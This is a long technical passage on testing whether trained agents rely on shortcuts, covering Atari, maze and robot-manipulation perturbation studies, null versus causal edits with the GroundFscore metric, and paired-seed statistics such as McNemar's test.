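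The comparison with people is also limited because people can work out what has changed in an unfamiliar version of a game and try something else, while the trained agents have to play it without further training. If people do well, the variant is playable by someone who can adapt, but a good policy for the original game might still not work without changes. For example, a policy that has learned the timing of Freeway's traffic may play the original game very well but fail when the road is empty.

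Freeway is still a better test than Kangaroo. The player guides a chicken across several lanes of traffic and gets a point for each crossing, so stopping the traffic does not remove the source of points. Delfosse and Blüml (2025), on the paper's website, list crossing a road with no cars driving on it as one of the simple tasks that agents fail. The tester only has to check that no car stops in the chicken's path, because the chicken moves straight up and down and could be blocked for good. If the path is clear, a player who walks straight ahead will score, and an agent that does worse than before has learned something narrower than how to cross a road.

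The agent may have learned to wait for a gap between moving cars, or to repeat a sequence of moves that happened to work. The second possibility is worth checking because the usual Atari set-up has little randomness. The *JAXtari* agents trained without "sticky actions", a common option that disrupts memorised sequences by sometimes making the game repeat the previous action. But their episodes began with up to 30 idle steps, which added some variety.

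The Atari results are convincing evidence that high-scoring agents often cannot handle small changes that people handle easily. The title's comparison with human intelligence is reasonable in that narrow sense. The stronger claim, that the drops in score reveal consistent reliance on shortcuts, is well supported in Pong, where one change isolates a specific cue. In Kangaroo and Seaquest, the missing points are a serious alternative explanation for the drops, and in Freeway the cue is still unknown.

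### The yellow gem and the red line

Setting two cues against each other avoids the question of whether a variant is harder, but the two objects have to be equally easy to see and reach. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent preferred the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 82% to 94%. Chance alone cannot explain this preference, but the disappearing objects that Ramanauskas and Şimşek noticed might explain part of it.

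The largest mazes were 25 squares wide, and each square was 2 or 3 pixels across in the agent's picture, so the line could vanish about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. The gem was also a slightly different yellow from the line the agent had trained on, and the red line had a few yellow pixels.

Poor visibility could account for a good part of the apparent preference, but an agent with no preference would be unlikely to choose the gem 89% of the time. If such an agent headed for whichever object it could see, and picked one at random when it saw both or neither, it would choose the gem 50% of the time plus half the difference between how often the gem and the line are visible. The gem is visible 80% of the time and the line 50%, which gives 50 + (80 − 50)/2 = 65%.

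Ramanauskas and Şimşek then corrected the test. They used only 5-by-5 mazes, so both objects were always large enough to see, and drew new lines and gems in matching pure colours. They removed the dead ends and ended each episode when the agent reached either object. The smaller mazes also cut one training run from about 40 hours to 40 minutes, which let them train more than 1,000 agents and run more than 10 million test episodes.

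The first agent they trained in the repaired maze still preferred the yellow gem to the red line. So did most of the 100 agents that differed only in their seed, though several had no preference. The shrunken pictures alone therefore don't explain the original finding.

The proposed explanation, a general preference for colour over shape, does not account for why so many of these agents chose a green line over the yellow gem, since a green line is no more yellow than a red one. Reliance on particular colour channels explains the choice better, because an agent that relied on the green channel would see a green line but have trouble with a red one. The difference between the red and green results may have come from the mazes' textured backgrounds, whose colours are not evenly spread over the channels.

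To test this, the researchers trained 100 new agents in mazes with plain black backgrounds. The results for red and green lines were much more alike than before. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, the agents split about evenly, and many had no strong preference. How strongly an agent preferred green to red in that test explained 56% of the variation in its choices between the yellow gem and the red line (R² = 0.56). This is good support for the colour-channel explanation, but it leaves 44% of the variation unexplained.

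They also checked that the agents could still find their way around. Even a random agent usually bumped into an object before time ran out, so episode length was a much better measure than success in reaching one. Trained agents took 4 steps on average and random agents took 96. Most agents remained quick when choosing between the gem and the red line, but some became much slower when the line was blue. Yellow contains no blue light, so those agents may have had trouble recognising the blue line. If so, their choice of the gem is weak evidence about whether they care more about colour or shape.

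Repairing one fault in a perturbation can introduce another. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tried grey backgrounds, which made every line visible in all three channels. As they expected, the difference between the red and green lines disappeared, but many more agents could no longer navigate. The tester therefore needs to repeat the capability check after each repair.

Hidden objects may also have affected what the original agent learned. If the goal is often invisible during training, a policy that heads for visible objects and also uses some search routine, such as following the left-hand wall, will earn more reward than one that only heads for visible objects. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest this possibility. Even in their repaired mazes, some agents needed only 38 steps on average when both objects were made invisible, compared with 96 for a random agent. They could not identify the method those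 agents used.

Another result does not easily fit the colour-channel account. The researchers trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, so the line appeared only in the red channel. They expected this to remove the problem, because the agents no longer had a choice of channel. But when the agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half went for the line and half for the gem. The two objects are equally bright in the red channel, so an agent using only that channel would have to tell them apart by shape, and it had been trained on a line. The researchers had no explanation for the agents that chose the gem.

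## Testing changes that should alter behaviour as well as changes that should not

Moving the dish away from the cheese leaves the mouse's correct route unchanged, and so does recolouring a patch of wall. An agent can pass a test made up only of such changes while ignoring an input it needs. For example, a robot that never uses its instructions will do equally well however the tester rewords them. To catch this, the tester also has to make changes that call for different behaviour, such as naming another object in the instructions, and check that the agent responds.

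In their work on PerturBot, Liu and colleagues call a change a null edit if it alters what the agent receives but not the correct action, and a causal edit if it alters the correct action by a known amount. Decoys and control perturbations are null edits, provided the goal and the best way to reach it stay the same. The table lists suggested pairs of edits for four agents from earlier sections.

| Agent | Input under test | Null edit | Causal edit |
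|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse in a maze | Sight of the cheese | Move the dish, leave the cheese | Move the cheese, leave the dish |
| Pong agent | Height of the ball | Draw the opponent's paddle slightly to one side | Send the ball to a different height |
| Robot arm | Instruction | Reword the instruction | Name another object in the scene |
| Language-model agent doing household tasks | Text describing what it finds | Reword the description of an empty cabinet | Put the bowl in that cabinet, so that the description mentions it |

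### A navigation agent that did not use its map

In *Stubborn*, Luo, Yue and colleagues (2022) applied causal edits to SemExp, which had won a 2020 competition for agents that search unfamiliar simulated homes for an object such as a bed. SemExp builds a map of the home labelled with the objects it has seen. A planner receives the map and the name of the target and chooses where to explore next. In principle, the planner could learn to look for beds in bedrooms and refrigerators in kitchens.

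When the researchers gave SemExp perfectly accurate labels, it succeeded in 56.5% of episodes. They then shuffled the map's label layers, so that the layer for one kind of object held another kind's labels, and success was 54.7%. When they gave the planner the wrong target, such as a toilet when the task was to find a table, success was 55.0%. An agent that relied on labels to explore should have done much worse. Luo and colleagues used 200 episodes to analyse SemExp's failures. If each version also ran for 200, the standard error of each success rate is about 3.5 points, so neither drop is distinguishable from zero.

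SemExp did use labels to decide when to stop, though apparently not to decide where to look, so a test of whether it "uses labels" would have had no single answer. With its own error-prone labels, it succeeded only 17.9% of the time, mostly because it stopped at the wrong object, such as a sofa it had classified as a bed. Luo and colleagues attribute the gain from accurate labels to fewer of these false detections.

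Success is also a rather crude measure, because an agent given the wrong target might search different rooms and still come across the right object about as often. Comparing its routes before and after the edit would show whether its behaviour changed.

### Robots that repeat the familiar task

LIBERO, the simulated robot benchmark from an earlier section, tests policies on the same tasks they trained on, with only slight changes to the objects' starting positions. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adds four kinds of perturbation, which change the objects' appearance or size, their starting positions, the instruction or the surroundings. Some instruction changes only reword the task, while others set a new one. Recolouring an object or rewording an instruction should not change the robot's movements, but moving the object or naming a different target should.

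The paper tested three vision-language-action models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, which turn camera images and an instruction into arm movements. Each model ran 50 episodes per task. With reworded instructions, the success rate mostly stayed around 90% or higher. With a different target, it fell to 0% or 1%. When the objects were moved, OpenVLA and π0 scored 0%, and π0.5 scored between 8% and 38% depending on the set of tasks. The paper's headline result, a fall from above 90% to 0%, therefore comes from changes that required the robot to do something different.

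Zhou and colleagues also watched what the robots did when told to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket:

- When an unfamiliar but similar bottle stood in its place, the robot still succeeded.
- When a can of alphabet soup stood there, the robot picked up the soup.
- When nothing stood there, the gripper closed on air at the bottle's usual position.
- When the instruction was "xxx", the robot fetched the salad dressing as before.

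The last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the instruction "xxx" has no correct response. A policy that normally follows instructions might do the most familiar task when given a meaningless instruction. Grasping at air is more informative, because a policy that located the bottle by sight would have had nothing to reach for. The best test is to name another object that is present, because the robot then has a correct action to take.

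*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with seven kinds of perturbation. Changing the camera's viewpoint or the arm's starting pose lowered scores the most, in some models from about 95% to below 30%. Rewording the instructions lowered scores by 25.3 points on average, the second smallest drop. This might mean that the models understood language well, or that they barely used it.

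Fei and colleagues first blanked the instruction, and a model called OpenVLA-OFT still did about as well on the set of tasks that involve fetching different objects. When they blacked out all the camera images, success fell to nearly zero. They then kept the scene but named a different object in it. Success fell almost to zero, and in nearly all the episodes they examined, the robot fetched the original object. For instance, it picked up the alphabet soup when told to pick up the butter. With reworded instructions, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 99.0% of the time on the same set of tasks, so a tester who ran only that test would have judged its language skills nearly perfect.

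Fei and colleagues go too far in concluding that models tend to ignore instructions completely. On the set where one scene can have several tasks, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded only 53.2% of the time with reworded instructions, and rewording cannot hurt a policy that ignores the words. Dong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Language Matter?*, translated LIBERO's instructions into ten languages and found that success fell by 30–50% when they were not in English. These policies probably use the instruction mainly where the scene leaves more than one task possible, as the LIBERO results of Lian and colleagues suggested.

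*Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts*, which introduced the LIBERO-Gen benchmark in 2026, describes the same combination of failures. High-scoring models behaved the same way when the meaning of the task changed, but failed after trivial changes to the surroundings. The best of them, π0.5, scored 64.0% on new combinations of familiar spatial arrangements and 21.2% on new combinations of tasks.

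Scores on robustness benchmarks have since improved, and newer benchmarks such as *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) have appeared. The model in *ΔWAM* (2026) scored 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus overall and 91.2% on its language perturbations. But those perturbations only reword the instruction, so the 91.2% does not measure whether the robot would fetch the butter if asked to.

### Combining both kinds of edit in one score

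Liu and colleagues combine the two tests in a measure called GroundFscore. It does not require the robot to move. The tester gives the policy a recorded observation, then an edited version, and compares the two actions the policy outputs. Let π(o) be the action for observation o, which includes the images, the instruction and the state of the arm, and let π(e(o)) be the action for the same observation after edit e.

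The spurious response R measures how much the policy changes its action after null edits. It is the average size of the change divided by the size of the correct action a*:

R = average of ‖π(e(o)) − π(o)‖ / ‖a*‖

The causal sensitivity S measures how much of the required change the policy makes after causal edits. If Δa* is the required change, then

S = average of ⟨π(e(o)) − π(o), Δa*⟩ / ‖Δa*‖²

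The angle brackets mean multiplying the two changes coordinate by coordinate and adding the results. S is 1 if the policy makes exactly the required change and 0 if it makes none.

Suppose an arm has to move 10 cm to the right to reach a bowl, so a* = (10, 0), and a cup is 10 cm straight ahead, at (0, 10). If the instruction names the cup instead, the movement should change by (−10, 10), whose squared length is 200. If the arm moves to (5, 5), halfway between the two, its movement changes by (−5, 5). The dot product of the two changes is 50 + 50 = 100, so S = 100/200 = 0.5. If rewording the instruction without changing the target shifts the movement from (10, 0) to (10, 2), the change has length 2, so R = 2/10 = 0.2.

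Liu and colleagues limit both quantities to the range from 0 to 1 and take the harmonic mean of S and 1 − R:

GroundFscore = 2S(1 − R) / (S + 1 − R)

The harmonic mean for the arm in this example is 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 / 1.3 = 0.62. The table compares this arm with three simpler policies.

| Policy | Movement after rewording | Movement after naming the cup | R | S | GroundFscore | Ordinary average of S and 1 − R |
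|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the instruction | (10, 0) | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Goes to the cup after any change of wording | (0, 10) | (0, 10) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Responds correctly | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Responds partly | (10, 2) | (5, 5) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

For the policy that reacts to everything, R is 1.41 before the limit applies. An ordinary average would give half the maximum score to both this policy and the one that ignores the instruction, though neither distinguishes a rewording from a new task. The harmonic mean gives both zero. If a policy reacts strongly to null edits and never moves in the required direction after causal edits, the formula becomes 0/0, and the sensible convention is to record zero.

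A high S does not guarantee that the arm reaches the right object, because the formula ignores movement at right angles to the required change. If the arm in the example moved to (10, 20) after the tester named the cup, its change would be (0, 20). The dot product with the required change, (−10, 10), is 200, so S = 1, but the hand would be 14 cm from the cup.

Liu and colleagues took the required change from pairs of expert recordings that started in the same state, one made under the original condition and one under the edited condition. They discarded causal edits that required only a tiny change, since dividing by a very small number makes S unstable. Their policy uses random noise to generate actions, so they used the same noise before and after each edit to avoid counting randomness as a response.

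Game agents usually choose from a short list of moves, which have no meaningful size or direction, so a tester can count moves instead. Suppose a mouse is tested at 200 maze junctions where its first move is correct and where moving the cheese would change the correct move. It keeps its move in 190 cases when the dish moves, and switches to the new correct move in 60 cases when the cheese moves. The two rates are 0.95 and 0.30, and their harmonic mean is 0.46. The test uses junctions because a corridor offers only one sensible direction, whatever the agent is looking for.

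### PerturBot's robot experiments

Liu and colleagues tested the score on a real two-armed robot that had to put a named object in a named container. Each of the 50 test layouts had six objects and three containers. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 500 ordinary demonstrations, and it succeeded in 42% of the layouts.

PerturBot changes the training data in three ways. It adds distracting objects to the wrist camera's images, gives more detailed descriptions of the task, and includes clips of random or failed movements with labels that describe what the arm actually did. Success rose to 84%. The GroundFscore rose from 0.28 to 0.62 for visual edits, from 0.24 to 0.57 for language edits, and from 0.19 to 0.53 for edits to the state of the arm. Doubling the number of ordinary demonstrations without these changes brought success to 48% and raised each score by only 0.01.

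The researchers also tested the behaviours directly, running 50 trials per policy for each probe. In one probe, they placed a distracting object near the wrist camera and recorded whether the robot picked it up. In a matching probe, they checked whether the robot selected an object when the instruction named it. Another pair of probes compared what the robot did after a secure grasp with what it did after its gripper had closed on nothing.

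| Policy | Picks the distractor | Picks the instructed object | Lifts after a secure grasp | Lifts after an empty grasp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 68% | 88% | 94% | 82% |
| Wrist camera removed | 12% | 48% | 90% | 88% |
| PerturBot | 20% | 90% | 92% | 24% |

Removing the wrist camera gave the best result on the distractor test, although the difference between 12% and 20% is only four trials in 50 and could easily be chance. But the robot without the camera selected the instructed object in only 48% of trials, because it had also lost information it needed. PerturBot made the robot less distractible without this drawback. Similarly, a robot that never lifts would pass the empty-grasp test perfectly but be useless.

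Null edits need checking too, because a distracting object in the arm's path changes the correct action. Liu and colleagues tried placing distractors anywhere in the wrist view during training, including on the path to the target. The recorded movements were then sometimes wrong for the edited images, and the success rate was 40%, slightly below that of ordinary fine-tuning. A tester who made the same mistake would count a necessary detour as a spurious response. Liu and colleagues also used physical objects in the robot trials, so a policy could not pass by detecting traces of image editing.

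They tested changed verbs in a simulator because the real robot had only one kind of task. They chose five pairs of tasks in which the same object allowed two operations from the same starting position, such as pressing a stapler or moving it. They set up the scene for one task and gave the instruction for the other. In 100 trials, the ordinary policy carried out the instructed operation 36% of the time and the operation the scene was set up for 52% of the time. With PerturBot, the figures were 71% and 19%. Since the training data included both operations, the failures are hard to attribute to a missing skill.

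### How well the score predicts failures

Liu and colleagues computed GroundFscore on 100 recorded observations for each of 36 policies, trained under 12 conditions with three random seeds each. They ranked the policies by score and by how rarely they failed in trials aimed at the shortcuts. The rank correlation was 0.72, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.49 to 0.86. Ordinary task success predicted these failures much less well, with a correlation of 0.31 and an interval of −0.06 to 0.60.

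Each half of the score did worse alone, with a correlation of 0.44 for 1 − R and 0.38 for S. Using 1 − R alone also ranked the policy without a wrist camera above ordinary fine-tuning. These results support testing both kinds of edit, at least for these robots.

The 36 policies are not independent, because they share test cases and training methods. The confidence intervals account for this, but they don't show how well the score would work elsewhere. All the policies came from the same base model and learned the same pick-and-place task. Many also differed in whether they had training aimed at the shortcuts that the score and the failure trials measure, which probably made them easier to rank. The correlation could be considerably lower for a different robot or for policies with subtler differences.

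An offline score also cannot show whether a robot will finish its task, so Liu and colleagues call it "a diagnostic, not a certificate of task competence". Each comparison covers only 16 movement commands, about one second of motion, starting from a recorded situation. A policy might start towards the right object and then drop it, or drift into a position that the recordings never covered.

Averaging over observations can also hide a serious failure. Dong and colleagues found that instructions strongly influence some steps of a task and barely affect others. Suppose a robot is choosing its target in 10 of 100 test observations. If it ignores the instruction in those 10 but responds perfectly to causal edits in the other 90, S is still 0.9, though the robot may go for the wrong object every time.

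## Running nominal and perturbed episodes on paired seeds

Suppose a tester runs the mouse in 100 ordinary mazes, and then in 100 different mazes where the dish is away from the cheese. If the mouse finds the cheese less often in the second set, the moved dish may be responsible, or those mazes may be harder. Using the same 100 mazes in both conditions rules out the second explanation and usually gives a more precise estimate of the drop in success. The tester does this by reusing the random seeds and checking that they produced the same mazes.

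### What a seed fixes

Programs generate random numbers with an algorithm that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. In a maze test, the seed may determine the layout, the agent's starting square, the positions of the cheese and the dish, and later random events such as an enemy's moves. It may also determine the agent's actions, since many policies output a probability for each action and then draw one at random.

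One seed may not control all the randomness in an episode, because the level generator, the simulator and the policy often have separate random number generators. The tester has to seed each of them. To make a pair, the tester builds a maze from the seed, copies it and moves the dish in the copy, then runs the agent in both versions, resetting every generator to the same state before each run. Control perturbations should use the same seeds, much as the robot benchmark LIBERO-MOR uses a matched grid of tasks and seeds.

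Statisticians call this method common random numbers. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) traces it to simulations in the 1950s.

### How pairing breaks

Pairing can fail without any error message. Suppose the code that moves the dish draws a random number to choose the new square. Every later event then gets the next number in the sequence instead of the one it got in the nominal episode, so an enemy that would have turned left may turn right. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) describes the same fault in epidemic simulations. A vaccine that never works should leave the epidemic unchanged, but the program draws a number for each vaccinated person to check whether the vaccine worked, and this shifts all the later draws.

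In the maze, the tester can avoid this by choosing the dish's new square with a separate generator. But once the agent behaves differently, the two episodes can still use different random numbers for the same event. If the agent takes a longer route and meets an extra enemy, that enemy uses numbers meant for something else. Klein and colleagues note that paired simulations quickly lose their correlation after the first difference. They give each kind of decision its own stream of random numbers and set each stream to a known point at every time step. Buffalo and colleagues instead compute each number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "enemy 3, step 40", so earlier draws don't affect it.

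If paired episodes stop using the same random numbers for the same events, the comparison becomes less precise, but the estimated average fall in performance stays unbiased because each condition still gets valid random numbers. Starting the two conditions from different sets of states is a more serious problem, because one set may be harder, which would bias the estimate.

*Verifying Test-State Identity in Paired Evaluation of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Islam, 2026) shows that episodes meant to be paired can start from different states. Islam ran LIBERO tasks in LeRobot, an open-source robotics library. The simulator ran four episodes side by side and started a new one in each slot when the old one ended. Islam used scripted controllers that ended early in two slots and late in the other two. The second group of episodes should have started from states 4, 5, 6 and 7, but it started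 from 20, 5, 22 and 7. When all the episodes in a run had the same length, the starting states matched in all 160 pairs.

A perturbation test could easily trigger this fault, because successful episodes usually end early while failures often run until the time limit. If the perturbation makes the agent fail more often, it also changes when slots become free, which changes which starting states come next. In another mode of the software, which used one slot, all ten episodes started from the same state. Islam could not tell whether LeRobot or the test code was responsible.

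Language-model agents are hard to pair even in a fixed environment. Testers sometimes set the model's temperature to zero so that it always chooses the most probable next piece of text. But *GYROval* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, got 80 different answers from 1,000 runs at temperature zero. All 1,000 answers were identical when the software made the calculations independent of how the server grouped requests. Such deterministic settings can slow a model by about a third, and commercial services don't guarantee them.

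Setting the temperature to zero can also change the agent under test. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran coding agents ten times each on 500 software problems. One agent solved 31.4% of the problems on average at its usual temperature and 20.4% at zero. Its scores varied about as much from run to run at both temperatures, so using zero would have weakened the agent without improving the pairing.

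Live websites can change between the nominal and the perturbed episode. *WebForge* (2026) cites a finding that 12% of the sampled tasks in one web benchmark expired within a year, and *TimeWarp* (2026) adds that websites may block automated visitors. A private copy of the site solves these problems, but page loads can still time out. In *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026), an agent using GPT-5.4-mini attempted each shopping task three times on such a copy. It succeeded at least once on 46.5% of the tasks and all three times on 27.8%, so the outcome changed between runs on nearly one task in five.

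In tests on a physical robot, a seed can't control friction or the exact position of a cup. The tester can still put the objects back in the same marked places and seed the policy's random numbers, as *When One Step Is Enough* (2026) does.

### Checking with an empty perturbation

An empty perturbation runs the perturbation code but leaves the environment unchanged. For example, the code chooses a new square for the dish, moves it there and puts it back before the episode starts. If the pairing works, every such episode should match its nominal episode step by step. Comparing only the outcomes could miss a difference, because an agent can succeed by two different routes.

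Buffalo and colleagues point out that a mismatch proves there is a fault, but a fault can also go undetected when the episodes match. For instance, the code might draw a random number only when the dish moves. An empty version of the perturbation that skipped the move would match the nominal episodes exactly, but the real perturbation would still shift every later draw. The empty version should therefore run as much of the real code as possible.

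The tester should also record the starting state of every episode and compare the records before doing any statistics, as Islam recommends. A state number may not be enough, so Islam also computes a fingerprint from the simulator's state, the robot's state and the first camera image. In a perturbation test, the fingerprint must leave out whatever the tester changed on purpose.

With a hosted language model or a physical robot, even a correctly implemented empty perturbation won't reproduce every episode. It is still useful as a placebo because it shows how often outcomes change when nothing was deliberately changed.

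### Why pairing makes the comparison more precise

For each seed, let X be 1 if the agent succeeds in nominal conditions and 0 if it fails, and let Y be the same for the perturbed condition. The fall on that seed is D = X − Y, which is 1 if the perturbed episode loses a success, −1 if it gains one and 0 if the outcome stays the same. If μ_X and μ_Y are the averages of X and Y over all possible seeds, and E means an average over seeds, the variance of D is

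Var(D) = E[((X − μ_X) − (Y − μ_Y))²]

Multiplying out the square gives

Var(D) = E[(X − μ_X)²] + E[(Y − μ_Y)²] − 2E[(X − μ_X)(Y − μ_Y)]

= Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2Cov(X, Y)

The average fall over n independent seeds has a standard error of √(Var(D)/n). If the two conditions use different seeds, their outcomes are independent and the covariance is zero. When they share seeds, and seeds that are easy in one condition tend to be easy in the other, the covariance is positive, so the standard error is smaller.

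*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) shows that when both conditions have the same variance and their correlation is ρ, n pairs are as informative as n/(1 − ρ) unpaired seeds per condition. A correlation of 0.5 therefore doubles the effective number of seeds.

Pairing doesn't reduce variance when the covariance is zero. The covariance is zero if the agent succeeds on every nominal seed, because X then never varies. It is close to zero if the outcome depends almost entirely on noise that the seed doesn't control, as it may for a robot with an unreliable grip.

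Negative covariance makes a paired comparison less precise than an unpaired one. Suppose a maze has two doors, the cheese is equally likely to be behind either, and the perturbation moves it to the other door. An agent that always takes the left door succeeds in exactly one condition on every seed. The per-seed difference D is therefore always 1 or −1, with a variance of 1, compared with 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for independent seeds. Treating the paired results as independent doesn't fix this, because it makes the calculated standard error too small.

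### A worked example with 100 seeds

Suppose the mouse reaches the cheese on 80 of 100 seeds in nominal conditions and on 65 of the same seeds when the dish moves. The table shows how the outcomes pair up.

| | Perturbed success | Perturbed failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal success | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Nominal failure | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

The success rate falls by 15 percentage points, from 80% in the nominal condition to 65% in the perturbed one. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with success rate p is p(1 − p), which gives 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16 for the nominal condition and 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275 for the perturbed one. If these results came from separate sets of seeds, the standard error of the fall would be √((0.16 + 0.2275)/100) = 0.062, or 6.2 percentage points.

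The covariance is the share of seeds on which the agent succeeds in both conditions minus the product of the two success rates, which here is 0.60 − 0.80 × 0.65 = 0.08. The variance of D is then 0.16 + 0.2275 − 0.16 = 0.2275, and the standard error over 100 seeds is √(0.2275/100) = 0.048, or 4.8 points. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the drop in success rate runs from 6 to 24 points with pairing and from 3 to 27 without it. An unpaired test would need about 170 seeds per condition to be as precise.

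The seeds where the outcome changed are the discordant pairs. McNemar's test (1947) uses only these pairs, because the 75 seeds with the same outcome in both conditions don't indicate whether the perturbation helps or hurts. If the perturbation made no difference to the success rate, each discordant pair would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain.

The exact test asks how often 25 fair tosses would give a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5:

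p = 2 × [C(25,0) + C(25,1) + … + C(25,5)] / 2²⁵ = 2 × 68,406 / 33,554,432 = 0.004

C(25,k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 25 pairs are gains, and the factor of 2 covers the opposite result, with 20 or more gains. A split this uneven would occur by chance about once in 250 tests. Treating the two conditions as unpaired would give a p-value of about 0.02.

*When One Step Is Enough* uses the exact formula for fewer than 25 discordant pairs and a chi-square approximation otherwise. The approximation gives 0.005, so the choice of formula makes little difference here. The exact version is easy to compute at any size, and *NeutronGym* (Ding and Do, 2026), a study of language models that design scientific instruments, uses it throughout. *NeutronGym* also reports the numbers of losses and gains next to each p-value, so readers can see how few episodes a result may depend on.

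Islam uses invented numbers to show how bad pairing can affect this test. With 40 correctly matched pairs, a 15-point difference in success rate gives a p-value of 0.109. With mismatched starting states, the difference is 40 points and the p-value is 0.00003. Pairing the same results differently can't change the difference between two success rates, so the example assumes that the wrong starting states also changed the outcomes, which is realistic if some states are harder than others.

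### Repeating each seed

Some of the 20 losses in the worked example might have happened without the perturbation. Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, measured how often this happens with π0.5, the robot model from the previous section. They kept the model's weights fixed and added a system that briefly took control when the arm stalled. They ran four simulated tasks on 324 seeds each, three times with the system and three times without, giving 972 pairs per task. As a placebo, they also re-ran the robot without the system.

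Three nominal runs on the same seed produced different outcomes on 39% to 60% of seeds, depending on the task, because actions were sampled randomly. When the researchers also seeded the action sampling, three runs produced the same outcome on each of the 100 seeds they tried.

On a task of hitting a block with a hammer, the plain robot succeeded 54.0% of the time. Re-running the episodes without a perturbation turned 36.8% of its successes into failures and 43.2% of its failures into successes. Each kind of change occurred in about 20% of all episodes, so the success rate stayed the same. But a tester who saw 36.8% of successes become failures under a perturbation, and ignored the failures that became successes, might wrongly conclude that the robot was fragile.

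The correction system turned 63.5% of failures into successes on this task, but about two thirds of those changes could have come from a plain re-run. The net gain was 13.5 points, with a 95% interval of 9.4 to 17.7. Similarly, a net fall can be good evidence that a perturbation hurts an agent, even when we can't tell which individual losses it caused.

Sheng and colleagues left the sampling unseeded in their main experiment because a robot in use also acts randomly. A reasonable approach is to seed everything for the empty-perturbation check, then let the policy sample freely and run each seed several times for the main measurement. Repeated runs are also useful for language-model agents. Bjarnason and colleagues found that a single run's score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which of ten runs they looked at, so a fall of 3 points between one nominal run and one perturbed run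 may be noise.

McNemar's test requires independent pairs, and repeated runs on the same seed are not independent. If the mouse is deterministic and the tester runs all 100 seeds three times, the result is 300 pairs, with 60 losses and 15 gains. The test then gives a p-value below one in a million instead of 0.004, even though the repeats added no information.

Sheng and colleagues avoid this with a seed-cluster bootstrap. They draw 324 seeds at random, with replacement, from the original 324, keep all three pairs from each drawn seed together, and calculate the difference in success rates. They repeat this 20,000 times and use the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. For the deterministic mouse, this method would give about the same interval with three repeats as with one. A simpler option is to average the fall in success rate over each seed's repeats and calculate the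 standard error from those averages.

Success rates can also drift between sessions. Sheng and colleagues ran the same code on the same 108 seeds in eleven separate sessions, with three runs per seed in each session. The success rates spanned 14.5 points, while chance would explain a span of roughly 9 points or somewhat more. They did not identify a cause. A tester should therefore alternate between nominal and perturbed episodes in the same session instead of comparing new perturbed results with an old nominal score.

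### Evaluation seeds and training seeds

An evaluation seed determines an episode. A training seed determines things like the network's initial parameters and the order of its training experiences, so it affects which policy training produces. Running 10,000 episodes on one trained network measures that network precisely, but is weak evidence about what the same training method would usually produce.

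Ding and Do trained an eight-billion-parameter language model to adjust simulated instruments for neutron experiments. It solved 76.7% of 300 new problems with one training seed and 69.0% with another. In a different experiment, they trained a model on three kinds of problem twice, changing only the seed. On one kind of problem, the first model solved 55.0% and the second 2.3%. The confidence intervals on their main results account only for the choice of test problems, not for variation between training seeds.

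A tester who wants to make a claim about one agent can test that agent alone. To make a claim about a training method, the tester should train several networks, measure the fall in performance for each, and estimate the uncertainty from the variation between networks. Suppose five networks show falls of 2, 5, 15, 30 and 33 points. The average is 17 with a standard error of 6.3, and with only five networks the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 34. Running more episodes per network would hardly narrow this interval.

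Testers can also pair training seeds when comparing two training methods. Sharma trained simulated governments with and without a universal basic income on 22 shared seeds, which controlled both the training and the simulated economy. When the aim was to balance output and equality, the basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality, by 0.039. The 95% interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing and −0.097 to 0.018 without. Pairing narrows the interval only if the two training runs use the seed in similar ways, which may not be true of two very different algorithms.

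### How many seeds to run

The number of seeds depends on the smallest fall that matters, δ, and the share of seeds likely to be discordant, q. Since the variance of D is q − δ², the approximate number of paired seeds is

n = 7.85 × (q − δ²) / δ²

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of size δ at the usual 5% significance level. The table assumes a nominal success rate of 80% and outcomes that change on 25% of seeds.

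| Fall to detect | Paired seeds | Seeds per condition without pairing |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 80 | 135 |
| 10 points | 190 | 290 |
| 5 points | 780 | 1,090 |

The exact test needs slightly more. It also can't give a p-value below 0.05 with fewer than six discordant pairs, since even five losses and no gains give 2/32 = 0.0625. *AgentPerturb* (2026) tests language-model agents on 25 tasks per benchmark and runs each task once normally and once with each of 12 kinds of perturbation. With 25 tasks and pass-or-fail outcomes, the fall under a single kind of perturbation must be at least 24 percentage points to be significant.

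More seeds usually help more than more repeats. Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*, show that the variance of a robot's average score over K seeds with J runs each is

(σ² + B/J) / K

where σ² is the variation in difficulty between seeds and B is the noise between runs on the same seed. More repeats reduce only the second term. If two robots face the same seeds, and each seed's difficulty affects both equally, σ² cancels from the comparison and only the noise is left.

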